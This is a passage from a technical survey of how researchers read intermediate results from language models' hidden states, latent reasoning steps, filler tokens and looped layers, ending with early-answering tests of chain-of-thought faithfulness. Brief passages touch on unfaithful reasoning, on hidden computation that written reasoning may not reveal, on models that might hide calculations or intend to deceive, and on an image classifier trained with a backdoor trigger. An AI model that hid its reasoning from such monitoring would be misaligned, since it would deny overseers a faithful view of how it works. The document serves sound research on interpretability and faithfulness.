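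To test whether the model used the stored values, the researchers overwrote one latent vector at a time with an average of vectors from other prompts. If those prompts had the same intermediate values, accuracy stayed the same. If they had different values, accuracy fell only when the researchers overwrote the third or fifth vector. Even random vectors in the last two positions did not lower accuracy.

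They then replaced the fifth vector with an average that represented a different second value. On the team problem, a vector for 18 should change 8 + 16 = 24 into 8 + 18 = 26. The model gave the predicted new answer much more often than with a random vector, though still not very often. The question was unchanged and still implied the original answer.

Another experiment tested how well the model could answer from its latent vectors without the question's numbers. The researchers blurred the numbers by averaging the model's hidden states over 50 versions of each template, and the model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% in normal runs. Vectors from other prompts with the same intermediate values worked equally well, while vectors with different values did not help.

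The vectors' useful content was therefore mostly the two intermediate values, but these explain only part of the model's accuracy. The researchers also found signs of the intermediate values and the final answer in the hidden states over the question, before latent reasoning began. So although the latent vectors show the values in the expected order, the model may have started the calculation earlier.

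### Steps that store and steps that compute

*Scratchpad Thinking* (Goyal, Peters and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general pattern for CODI, in which even-numbered latent steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps perform operations on them. When Goyal and colleagues forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the computation steps.

The jump after step five in the Llama model fits this pattern. The patching results are harder to reconcile with it, because the Llama model was sensitive at its third and fifth vectors, while Goyal and colleagues found that interfering with numbers did the most damage at even-numbered steps. The two studies may number the same steps differently. The Llama model produces one vector at the start marker and six more in its latent steps, so if the count started after the marker, the third and fifth vectors would be the results of steps two and four.

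A separate analysis of CODI on GPT-2 found that the top token was an intermediate result at odd-numbered positions and an apparently random character at even-numbered ones. The even-numbered positions attended most strongly to the position just before them, which is consistent with copying a result for later use. Once the calculations were complete, the top token settled on a number one operation away from the model's answer, like the 16 in the team problem.

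If CODI does alternate in this way, the model may be storing a number that the next operation needs during a flat stretch in its S(*k*) curve, rather than doing nothing.

### Final answers under a tuned lens

Another researcher applied tuned lenses to the same Llama model. On the team problem, a tuned lens appeared to show the final answer at latent steps one, three and five, where the logit lens had shown only intermediate values. This would suggest that the latent vectors contain the answer in coordinates that the logit lens can't decode.

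However, this example doesn't show that a correct answer was readable early, because the researcher counted 10 as the final answer and the right answer is 24. The three numbers in the question, 3, 5 and 2, add up to 10. The lens may have picked up a real but mistaken prediction if the model itself answered 10, but it found something else if the model answered 24.

Results over many problems didn't settle where the answer was. The final answer appeared among the lens's top tokens most often at steps two and four, not at the odd-numbered steps from the first example. This held for lists of one to ten top tokens. The researcher had expected a lens trained on CODI's latent vectors to do better than one trained on ordinary text positions, but it did worse.

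In a later experiment, the researcher asked how many of a company's 600 employees had received neither a promotion nor a bonus, if 30% had been promoted and 10% had received a bonus. The expected answer is 360, but in some places the tuned lens gave 720 or 350. The researcher described these as approximations because 720 is twice the answer and 350 is 10 less. Neither was among the most common answers in the lens's training data. However, almost any number can be related to 360 by some simple operation, so such results are weak evidence unless the researcher decides in advance which relations count.

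The researcher also concluded that the answer did not appear at a consistent layer or latent step, so these experiments don't reliably identify the first step at which CODI's answer is correct.

### Chains with only one possible order

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used problems in which each value depends on the one before it. The model receives a list of numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and updates a running value *s*:

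$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

Here "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the list 4, 9, 3, the running value starts at 4 and becomes 4 × 9 + 1 = 37. The next update gives 37 × 3 + 1 = 112, which leaves a remainder of 12. This is a two-hop problem because it needs two updates, and 37 is its only intermediate value.

Liang and Pan trained small CODI models on these problems, usually with three layers and six latent steps. On two-hop problems, the logit lens gave the intermediate value an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at every latent step. Linear probes recovered it almost perfectly. The probes could not recover the last input, the 3 in this example, from the latent steps, but could after the end marker. The model apparently computed 37 early, kept it through the latent steps, and combined it with the 3 only just before answering.

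Activation patching supports this account. Liang and Pan changed one input so that the model answered wrongly, then copied in hidden states from the original run. When they changed the second input, copying the state at the start marker could restore every answer. Copying a state from the first latent step restored about 80% of answers, and one from the second about 70%, while states from later steps restored none. When they changed the last input, copying latent states did not help, but copying the state at the answer position restored every answer.

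In a related test, they copied hidden states between two problems that had the same last input but different intermediate values. Copying at the first latent step changed the model's answer to the other problem's answer in 80% of cases. At the fifth step, this happened in only 0.5% of cases, although the intermediate value was still readable there.

The design of the test explains part of this difference. Changing the first latent vector also changes all the vectors that the model computes from it, whereas changing the fifth leaves four earlier copies of the original value in place. To test the copies separately, Liang and Pan first blocked the answer position from attending to the two markers and the latent steps, which reduced accuracy on problems that the model normally solved to 3.8%. They then allowed attention to one position at a time. Accuracy was 80–97% with any one of the first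 four latent steps, 47% with the fifth and 28% with the sixth. The model could therefore partly use the late copies, but the earlier ones worked better.

Three-hop problems have two intermediate values, which usually became readable in the right order. The first appeared early in the latent steps and the second near the end marker. Patching results matched this order. Patching could undo changes to the first two inputs early in the latent reasoning, but a change to the third input was easiest to undo at the end marker. Most of the models that Liang and Pan trained with different random seeds and small changes in architecture showed the full sequence. In some, only the second intermediate value became readable.

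With four or more hops, the sequence usually contained only the last one or two intermediate values. On five-hop problems, for example, the second-to-last value appeared early in the latent steps and the last one appeared late. The same happened with 31 hops, and allowing up to 20 latent steps did not reliably lengthen the sequence.

This looks like a shortcut, and the arithmetic makes one possible. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 can give only five results. Running values of 3 and 8 both become 30, so the result doesn't depend on which one the model had. In general, multiplying by *x* merges values in groups of *d*, where *d* is the largest number that divides both *x* and 50. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 merge values. In a long list, only about 0.7 inputs on average follow the last one that does so. The model can therefore often do well with a rough summary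 of the early inputs and a precise record of the last few updates.

With a prime number such as 41 in place of 50, no input merges values, so the early inputs keep their full effect on the answer. The last intermediate value was then no longer readable in the latent steps. Accuracy on lists of up to 32 numbers was 8.7% with 41, compared with 44.0% with 50 and 91.1% with 48. A model that wrote out every step reached 100% with 41, so a network of this size could learn the task. Liang and Pan found a similar contrast when they replaced the arithmetic with fixed lookup tables, only some of which merged values.

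The values are therefore missing for different reasons. With 50, the model could often succeed without tracking the whole sequence. With 41, it mostly failed to solve the problem, so there is no reason to think the lens failed to detect a correct calculation.

### Calculations over meaningless tokens

Coconut and CODI learn during training to use latent steps. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found comparable hidden calculations in large models without such training. They studied DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion). They put filler, such as a row of dots, a counting sequence or the alphabet, before the point where the model had to answer each question. The examples in the prompt gave answers without written reasoning.

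| Task | Example | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Two-fact addition | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| | | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Letter position | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| | | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | A value defined through other variables | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
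| | | Kimi K2 (easier version) | 18% | 36% |

The content of the filler hardly mattered as long as it was orderly. On one-fact addition, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower with scrambled filler than with orderly filler. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because those positions can't attend to a question that comes after them.

The filler helped Qwen 3 480B, another large model, slightly on letter positions but not on addition. The filler also worked when a newer model, Kimi K2.5, generated it itself. Kimi's accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8% when it produced 25 counting tokens before answering.

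Brauer and colleagues used attention patterns to trace how the filler helped. Without filler, up to 15.8% of the answer position's attention in DeepSeek V3 went to the question. With filler, this fell to 3–4% at the same layer, and 13–18% went to the filler. The filler positions attended to the question and to one another. Information could therefore pass from the question through the filler to the answer, with extra processing on the way.

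The logit lens showed some of what the filler positions contained. In problems such as adding the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), the first number was most readable in the first few filler positions and the second further along. When the model answered correctly, the sum (80 in this example) appeared only in the last layers just before the answer. These results are shares of problems at each layer and position, so they don't show that every run followed this order.

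The equations gave a less orderly sequence. In one problem, the variable bec is 50, cad is 2 × bec − 21, and the model must find 2 × cad − 29. The values in the calculation are, in order, 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129. The table shows how often the value at each step ranked among the top five numbers when Brauer and colleagues combined the lens's output from all the filler positions.

| Value | In the example | Among the top five numbers |
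|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 50 | 22% |
| First product | 100 | 42% |
| Middle variable | 79 | 95% |
| Second product | 158 | 86% |
| Answer | 129 | 65% |

The answer was readable more often than the first product, even though the obvious calculation needs that product first. A strict test could count many of these runs as shortcuts. But the model may go from 50 to 79 in one operation, without forming 100 as a separate value, or it may hold 100 too briefly for it to rank highly in a combined score.

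In this task, the values appeared in order mainly across layers, with earlier values in earlier layers, at many filler positions at once. Without filler, the same order appeared at the answer position in a single pass through the network. But when the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. A dot is therefore not equivalent to a reasoning step, so cutting the filler after ten dots would not necessarily stop the model partway through the equations.

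### Transplanting the filler

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on what the filler positions contained by replacing the KV cache at those positions with one from a different problem. The KV cache holds the stored vectors that later positions attend to. For example, the donor problem might be Mozart's age at death plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128), and the target problem the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (14 + 93 = 107). If the filler positions carry the first number, the transplant should make 128 more likely, even though the target question still refers to silicon.

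They ran 500 such pairs with 100 dots in DeepSeek V3. The transplant moved the donor's answer from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, the donor's answer moved from 236th to 15th place, and the model gave it in 6.4% of cases. The transplant changed the target's answer in 34.7% of cases. When it changed the answer, it usually disrupted the calculation rather than replacing one value with another.

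Brauer and colleagues then checked whether the lens identified the right positions. They paired two-fact problems that differed only in the first number. Each problem had 50 dots, which gave 53 filler positions. Transplanting all 53 positions raised the donor's answer by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 where the lens had often found the first number raised it by 65, while transplanting the other 41 raised it by 12. For the second number, transplanting 16 positions produced 85% of the full effect.

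This is stronger evidence than the order of the readings alone. The lens predicted where a change would affect the answer, and the transplants tested that prediction without using a lens.

### Recovering intermediates without an answer key

The searches described so far looked for numbers that the researchers already knew. Brauer and colleagues also built a procedure that doesn't need the correct values. It applies the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the network and subtracts each token's average probability across problems, which removes tokens that are common everywhere. It then adds up the remaining scores and gives the top 50 tokens to a judge, another language model that guesses what the first model was working on without seeing the question or the answer.

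Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, named the intermediate values in its first two guesses on 82–94% of correctly answered problems, depending on the task and model. For two-fact addition, the guesses had to include both numbers. Without a judge, the intermediate values were among the top two tokens of the relevant kind on 35–85% of problems. When Brauer and colleagues gave the judge a token list from a different problem, its success rate fell to about 1%, so it was not simply guessing common values.

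The judge helped most on two-fact addition with DeepSeek V3, where it raised recovery from 35% to 82%. When given only the numbers from each list, it scored 36%, so its advantage came from other tokens, such as element names. When those names stayed in but random numbers replaced the two correct ones, the judge still recovered both correct numbers 39% of the time. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge chooses among numbers in the list, but this result suggests that it could sometimes work out an atomic number from an element's name.

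This distinction affects how to interpret the 82% figure, because a token for tungsten shows that the model was representing tungsten, but not that it had already retrieved 74. The scores without a judge are therefore a better measure of whether the value itself was readable.

The choice of lens made little difference to where the values appeared. Brauer and colleagues fitted a Jacobian lens to DeepSeek V3 and compared it with the logit lens on 244 correctly answered two-fact problems. For both facts and their sum, the two lenses were most accurate at the same layer and position, where their accuracies differed by at most two percentage points. Gurnee and colleagues had found that the Jacobian lens was clearly better in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brauer and colleagues ranked only whole numbers against one another, which removes many of the meaningless tokens that can make the logit lens look worse.

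### When the facts are readable but the sum is not

Intermediate values can also help locate an error. On two-fact addition, Brauer and colleagues compared runs with right final answers to runs with wrong ones. The figures below are for ten dots and count only the two highest-ranked numbers.

| Model | Final answer | Both facts in the top two | Correct sum in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Right | 34% | 22% |
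| DeepSeek V3 | Wrong | 55% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | Right | 72% | 11% |
| Kimi K2 | Wrong | 82% | 1% |

In the wrong runs, the models had usually retrieved both atomic numbers, but the correct sum almost never appeared. Brauer and colleagues conclude that these runs failed at the addition, not the retrieval. The atomic numbers were readable even more often than in correct runs, probably because the sum rarely took one of the top two places.

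The missing sum is limited evidence of why the model made an error. In correct runs, the sum appears just before the answer, when the hidden state is close to the model's output. At that point, a wrong run is about to output a different number, so we would expect the correct sum to be missing whatever caused the error. The readable facts are more useful because they make a failure of memory less likely. Checking whether the model's wrong answer appears in place of the correct sum would help show what happened during the addition.

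Not all errors followed this pattern. On questions about capital cities, the name of the right city was readable less often in wrong runs, by 10 percentage points for DeepSeek V3 and 16 for Kimi K2. Some of those runs had probably failed to retrieve the city.

The Llama version of CODI also gave high probabilities to the correct intermediate values on problems that it got wrong. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found correct solutions in only a minority of the cases where a model answered incorrectly, but they required a complete chain of results and used varied word problems, where a model can choose the wrong operation from the start. A template such as two-fact addition always requires the same operation.

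### Beyond problems with one expected solution

When known values appear in order and changing one of them moves the answer in the predicted direction, that is good evidence that the model uses those values as steps. The evidence is strongest for short problems with a fixed structure, because the researchers could choose the numbers, predict the intermediate results, and construct pairs of problems that differed in only one value.

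Open-ended questions rarely have known intermediate results to look for. A model asked how to settle a dispute between neighbours could reach an answer in many reasonable ways, and few of the steps would be a single number or name. A researcher who fails to find an expected consideration can't tell whether the model skipped it, represented it differently or followed another line of reasoning.

Brauer and colleagues' procedure still depends on some knowledge of the task, although it needs no answer key. For addition, the judge's instructions specify how many numbers to look for. The subtraction step also needs a set of similar problems to calculate the averages from. Even within the letter task, recovery was lower for cities than for chemical elements, and telling the judge to look for a city improved its accuracy by up to 13 percentage points.

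Learning from written solutions may also have made the small models' intermediate values easier to read, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe cautioned. When Liang and Pan removed both the written-solution task and the matching term from CODI's training, the late intermediate values could no longer be read reliably. Removing only the matching term did not have this effect.

Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with discrete, nameable intermediates and to models that are not trying to hide their calculations. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens both end with the unembedding, so their agreement doesn't help with information that the vocabulary can't clearly express. A goal or an intention to deceive might still produce related words for a judge to interpret, but there would be no known intermediate result, such as 74 or 6, to check the interpretation against.

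## Answers that appear and disappear across layers and loops

An intermediate result such as Carmen's 30 can fade from the hidden states once the model has used it. A final answer can also fade before the model prints it. This happens in both ordinary and looped networks.

### Overthinking in image classifiers

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, studied this in image classifiers and called it overthinking. They attached six small classifiers to each network, at points from about 15% to 90% of the way through its computation. In their main example they froze the network and trained only these classifiers, which therefore worked as probes. They say a network overthinks an image if an internal classifier already gets it right. They call the extra layers wasteful if the final answer is also right, and destructive if it is wrong. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) makes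 the same distinction for written reasoning, using the terms "verbose" and "harmful".

The main example was VGG-16, a standard network, classifying small photographs into 200 classes. The table shows where each image first got the right label.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First right here | 24% | 15% | 14% | 6% | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Right here or earlier | 24% | 39% | 53% | 59% | 67% | 71% | 75% |

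The bottom row is S(*k*), and Kaya and colleagues call its last value "cumulative accuracy". The network's final output was right on 59% of the images, so on another 16% a right answer appeared earlier and was then lost.

Random guessing explains little of this, since seven independent guesses among 200 classes would include the right one only 3.4% of the time. Guessing among a few similar classes could explain more. If a photograph could show either of two dog breeds, one of seven readings will often be the right breed. The network also had low confidence in the right answers that later disappeared, about 0.3 on average compared with 0.6 for other right answers. When Kaya and colleagues stopped the network at its first confident answer, its accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.4% at most, far short of 75%.

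One network was deliberately trained to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of an image, so we know why its correct answers were lost in the later layers. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final layer 12%.

### Misleading examples in a prompt

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) reports a similar pattern in language models. The researchers gave each model up to 40 labelled examples before a classification question. The labels were correct in one condition and consistently swapped in another, so that, for example, every positive review was labelled "negative". They applied the logit lens at each layer and averaged accuracy over 14 datasets.

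In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples had right or swapped labels. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. After that, accuracy tended to rise with right labels and fall with swapped ones. To find the cause, Halawi and colleagues removed parts of GPT-J above layer 16.

| Removed from GPT-J | Accuracy, swapped labels | Accuracy, right labels |
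|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| All late layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Late attention only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Late feed-forward parts only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Late attention accounted for nearly all of the damage. Halawi and colleagues traced part of it to what they call false induction heads, which are attention heads that attend to similar earlier examples and copy their labels. Removing five heads closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between the two conditions. The effect was strongest in GPT-J, however. Removing the late layers raised accuracy by only 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, with standard errors of about 1.5 points on each accuracy.

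*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) later found two more groups of heads that help process false examples. It also warned that removing false induction heads could harm useful abilities, because related heads help a model pick up unusual rules, such as addition in base 8. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) found a sharper reversal in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. Lens accuracy was about 100% at layers 9 to 11 with both misleading and ordinary examples, but by layer 14 it had fallen to 0% with misleading examples and 49% with ordinary ones. Misleading labels therefore can't be the only reason that right answers faded. Activation patching at five layers recovered 89.2% of the difference between the two conditions, so the evidence doesn't come from the lens alone.

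A late reversal isn't always a mistake. If we take the swapped labels as instructions, a model that follows them is doing what the prompt asks. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a plainer example, where the prompt tells a 28-layer model not to say a certain word. When the model avoided the word, the word's probability under the logit lens peaked around layer 25 and then fell, so stopping at the peak would have made the word more likely to appear. When the model said it anyway, the probability kept rising through the last layers.

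### Counting letters

Language models are bad at questions like "How many p's are in apple?" In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that the models often have the right count and then suppress it. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 questions, split equally among the answers 1, 2 and 3. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

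Linear probes did much better, recovering the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers at the last token of the word. This included words absent from the probes' training data and questions that the model got wrong. Accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, so some of the information evidently did not reach that position.

To look for suppression, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens on about 100 questions that the model answered wrongly. They measured the gap between the answer the model eventually gave and the right one:

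$$\Delta_p = p_{\mathrm{given}} - p_{\mathrm{right}}$$

They then recorded how much each late component widened the gap, in percentage points.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward part, second-to-last layer | 4 | negligible |
| Attention, last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| Feed-forward part, last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

These figures show where the wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one, but the gap between them can widen without the right answer's probability falling. Suppose the right count is 2, and at a middle layer the lens gives "1" and "2" a probability of 0.1% each because unrelated words take up the rest. At the last layer, "1" has 50% and "2" has 30%. The gap has grown from 0 to 20 points, but the right answer is now 300 times more probable. Because Datta and colleagues selected questions that the model answered wrongly, the gap had to end above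 zero.

Activation patching gives some support without relying on the lens. Datta and colleagues took pairs of prompts with different counts, such as the number of a's in "apple" and in "ada", and copied parts of one run into the other. For one late attention head in Qwen, copying its output from the run with the desired count reduced the model's preference for that count by 10–15% of the difference between the two runs. However, this experiment used only prompts on which the model favoured the right count, while the lens experiment used only prompts it got wrong.

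The probes may also have computed the count themselves from a word's spelling. So there is fairly good evidence that late components favour a stock answer, but weaker evidence that they displace a finished count. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and versions trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern.

### Two lenses on Huginn

In a looped model the researcher also has to choose where in the loop to look. Huginn repeats a core of four layers before its closing layers produce the output. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, read its states in two ways. One was the logit lens, which goes straight to the unembedding. The other was the coda lens, which first runs the state through the model's closing layers, *C*:

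$$\mathrm{lens}_C(s) = \mathrm{softmax}(W\,\mathrm{norm}(C(\mathrm{norm}(s))))$$

The model ran 16 passes on arithmetic questions such as "(9 + 8) * 2", with instructions to give only the answer. The two lenses disagreed in a regular way. These are the top five tokens from two of the core layers in one example:

| Core layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
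| Fourth | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

Across 100 questions, almost none of the coda lens's top tokens at the first two layers were numbers or the beginnings of numbers, but nearly all were at the fourth layer. The logit lens gave many numbers at the first three layers and almost none at the fourth.

The coda lens's behaviour makes sense because in normal use the closing layers receive only the output of the fourth core layer. Applying the coda lens there is the same as stopping early at the end of a pass, and Huginn's training with varying numbers of passes prepared it for that. Lu and colleagues suggest that the logit lens gives different results at the fourth layer because that layer's output feeds both the next pass and the closing layers.

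An answer followed through every layer with the logit lens would therefore seem to vanish at the fourth layer of each pass and return at the next layer, even if the model had lost nothing. Comparing the same layer across passes avoids this artefact, so for their main test Lu and colleagues used the third layer with the logit lens and the fourth with the coda lens.

That test tracked the intermediate and final answers, all single digits, on 67 questions that Huginn got right. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model working step by step should first raise the rank of 6 and later the rank of 7. Instead, the intermediate and final answers both rose quickly in the first few passes, with the final answer usually ranked higher. Around the sixth pass, the two swapped order in most examples. Lu and colleagues think this could mean that the model was re-evaluating its answer, but they found no clear progression from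 the intermediate answer to the final one.

The quick early rise may not be specific to either number, because once a model predicts that a digit comes next, every digit ranks far above most of the vocabulary. Lu and colleagues used the word "the" as their comparison token, which can't rule out this explanation. An unrelated digit would have been a better control.

Extra passes also improved accuracy only slightly. On GSM8K, without written reasoning, Huginn scored 3.1% with 4 passes, 4.5% with 8 and 4.9% with 32, then stayed between 4.6% and 4.9% up to 256 passes. Going from 8 passes to 256 gained two correct answers out of 1,319 problems. When the model could write out its reasoning, it scored 24.9% under strict marking of the answer format and 38.1% under lenient marking. Lu and colleagues don't rule out hidden reasoning that their lenses can't detect, but any such reasoning solves few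 of these problems.

### Successful and failed runs

Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, decoded Huginn's states through the closing layers at four points in longer runs. They report that in successful runs the right digit enters the top five around the middle of the run, rises to first place and stays there, while in failed runs it fluctuates or drifts. They give six examples, in which a dash means the right digit was outside the top five.

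| Question | Top token at steps 16, 32, 48, 64 | Rank of right digit at the same steps |
|---|---|---|
| (1 × 1) + 6 = 7 | minus, 1, 7, 7 | –, 2, 1, 1 |
| (7 + 2) − 4 = 5 | minus, 1, 5, 5 | –, 2, 1, 1 |
| (3 × 2) + 1 = 7 | minus, 6, 6, 7 | –, 4, 3, 1 |
| (8 − 2) + 2 = 8 | minus, 6, 6, 6 | –, –, 5, 3 |
| (3 − 2) + 6 = 7 | minus, 1, 3, 4 | –, –, –, – |
| (6 − 4) + 5 = 7 | minus, 1, 2, 1 | –, –, –, – |

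The fourth run was not clearly a failure. Its top token was 6, the correct intermediate result, and the right answer was still climbing when the run ended. It looks much like the third run at an earlier stage, and might have succeeded with more steps. A record of only the top token would miss this climb and make the run look stuck on 6.

Step 16 shows why an unrelated digit is a useful control. For all six questions, the top five tokens at that step were a minus sign and the digits 1 to 4. If a researcher counted any answer in the top five as readable, every question with an answer from 1 to 4 would seem solved.

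Du and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from a run's hidden states whether its answer would be right. They report a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on SVAMP (simple arithmetic word problems), 0.88 on GSM8K, 0.81 on programming problems and 0.67 on CommonsenseQA. ROC-AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen right run higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Accuracy was lower when the classifier saw only the first few steps, improved as it saw more of the run, and then levelled off. Their proposed method, Latent Thinking Optimization, uses the classifier's scores instead of an answer key to choose among runs that start from different random states.

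The classifier averages the hidden states over every token of the model's output, and the hidden states at later tokens depend on the earlier output. Its predictions from the first few passes can therefore draw on text that took the full number of passes to produce, so they don't show that the right answer was readable after a few passes. When the classifier used only the first ten output tokens, its ROC-AUC on GSM8K fell from 0.88 to 0.74.

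### States that stay readable but stop working

The Huginn studies mostly observe the model without changing it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) combines lens readings with interventions in small looped transformers trained from scratch. In the main task, the model starts from one entity and follows a list of relations, much like going from a person to her employer and then to the employer's city. Training used at most 11 relations.

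MR-Loop, one of the two designs compared, keeps the current entity at an end marker and replaces it on each pass. On problems with 14 relations, the logit lens decoded the right entity there after every pass. A correct reading should disappear in this design because the model replaces each entity with the next one.

The sequence broke down on longer problems. With 29 relations, the lens found the right entity only 5.5% of the time for relations 12 to 19. Just before each pass they were testing, Liang and colleagues replaced the marker's state with the one from a shorter problem that had the same first 19 relations. Accuracy rose to 83.6%, about the same as in the shorter problem. The low readings therefore reflected a damaged state rather than a failure of the lens.

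The other design, DR-Loop, stores each entity at the position of the relation that leads to it, so earlier entities can remain readable while the model works on later ones. Liang and colleagues copied the state for the second entity to a later position in the sequence to test whether the model would apply the next relation to it. With a fresh copy, the entity that should come next reached a probability of 0.650. With a copy from five passes later, it reached only 0.038, even though the lens still identified the stored entity 96.9% of the time. Adding the average difference between fresh and older states, scaled to its typical size, to the older copy raised the probability to 0.698.

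So readability can stay flat while the model's ability to use the state changes greatly. Readability also declined when the model ran for too long. For the first 11 entities in 29-relation problems, the average probability of the right entity fell from 0.769 after 11 passes to 0.540 after 30. On 19-relation problems, final accuracy was 40.6% with 15 passes, the best setting, and 23.4% with 30.

A correct reading after a mistake didn't mean that the model had recovered. In one test, MR-Loop made an error on all 64 of the 29-relation problems. On 22 of them, the correct entity for a later pass appeared at the marker at least once. None of these 22 runs stayed correct through the remaining relations or ended with the right answer.

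### Plotting the whole trajectory

In Du and colleagues' fourth example, a plot of the right answer's rank or probability at every stop would show that the answer was still rising, which neither the first correct step nor stable match would show. The plot would also show the reversals that a first correct step hides.

Rank and probability can each mislead if used alone. When MR-Loop made its first error on the 29-relation problems, its top entity had an average probability of only 0.035, so ranking first meant very little. In the letter-counting example, the probability of "2" rose from near zero to 0.3 even though "2" fell behind "1". It is therefore useful to also measure the difference between the logits of the right answer and its strongest competitors, as Datta and colleagues do in their patching experiments. In the letter-counting example, this difference goes from 0 to ln(0.3/0.5),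 or about −0.5, which captures the fall of "2" behind "1" without implying that "2" was ever a likely output.

Averages can also be misleading. If the right answer ranks first on nine problems and 10,001st on the tenth, its average rank is 1,001, while the median is still 1. An average can also stay level while individual answers change in both directions. In Kaya and colleagues' VGG-16, accuracy barely changed between the sixth internal classifier (59.3%) and the final layer (58.6%). But the network classified 4% of the images correctly for the first time at the final layer, so it must also have lost the right answer on nearly 5% at that step.

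## Experiments that cut written reasoning short

Following an answer through layers or loops requires a lens, but with written reasoning, a researcher can cut the text after any sentence and make the model answer in words. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) began this line of work with a test called early answering. The test was designed to find out whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes or is already fixed before the reasoning begins.

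### How a forced answer works

A current reasoning model writes its chain of thought between two markers, one that opens the thinking and one that closes it, and then gives its answer. The researcher lets the model finish and splits the reasoning into steps, usually sentences or paragraphs. To get the forced answer at step *i*, the researcher then

1. keeps the question and the first *i* steps, and deletes the rest;
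2. adds the marker that closes the thinking;
3. adds the beginning of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is";
4. lets the model continue, and records the answer.

A chain of 100 sentences takes 101 forced answers, because the researcher also tests the question with no reasoning at all.

Studies differ in how much they let the model write after the cut. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions and allows one token, the letter of the answer. Scalena and colleagues allow up to 64 tokens. One of their models, Gemma, sometimes gave its answer as a calculation, such as "21 + 56 − 7 = 70", so it could still be working out the answer after the cut. Parekh and Goyal add an instruction to stop reasoning and answer from the text so far.

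### Eight tasks in 2023

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks, sampling 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards. The researchers cut the chains short and checked after each cut whether the model's answer matched the one it gave with the complete chain.

They summarised each task by plotting the share of matching answers against the share of the reasoning they had kept, then measuring the area above the curve. The area is 0 if every cut gives the same answer as the full chain, and it grows as more answers change. Four of the tasks show the range:

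| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area above the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

On three sets of science questions, including ARC Easy, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA it changed more than 60% of answers, and when the reasoning was cut short, the model's answer seldom matched its final one until the last two sentences. LogiQA ranked second in how much answers depended on the reasoning, yet reasoning raised accuracy there by only one percentage point.

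Accuracy alone explains some of the contrast between tasks. Suppose a model gets a share *A*₀ of questions right without reasoning and *A*_T with it. It must then be right both times, and so give the same answer, on at least

$$A_0 + A_T - 1$$

of the questions. For ARC Easy this is 92%, which leaves little room for reasoning to change anything. For AQuA the sum is negative and sets no limit.

This matters for another of Lanham and colleagues' conclusions, that larger models write less faithful reasoning on most tasks, meaning reasoning that less accurately represents how the model reached its answer. To save computation, they compared models by how often each gave the same answer with and without reasoning. A larger model may do this more often simply because it is right both times. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) divides this measure by a normalising term,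 and points out that the measure treats reasoning written after the model has settled on its answer as less faithful. Lanham and colleagues say that such reasoning can still be faithful.

### Easy and hard questions

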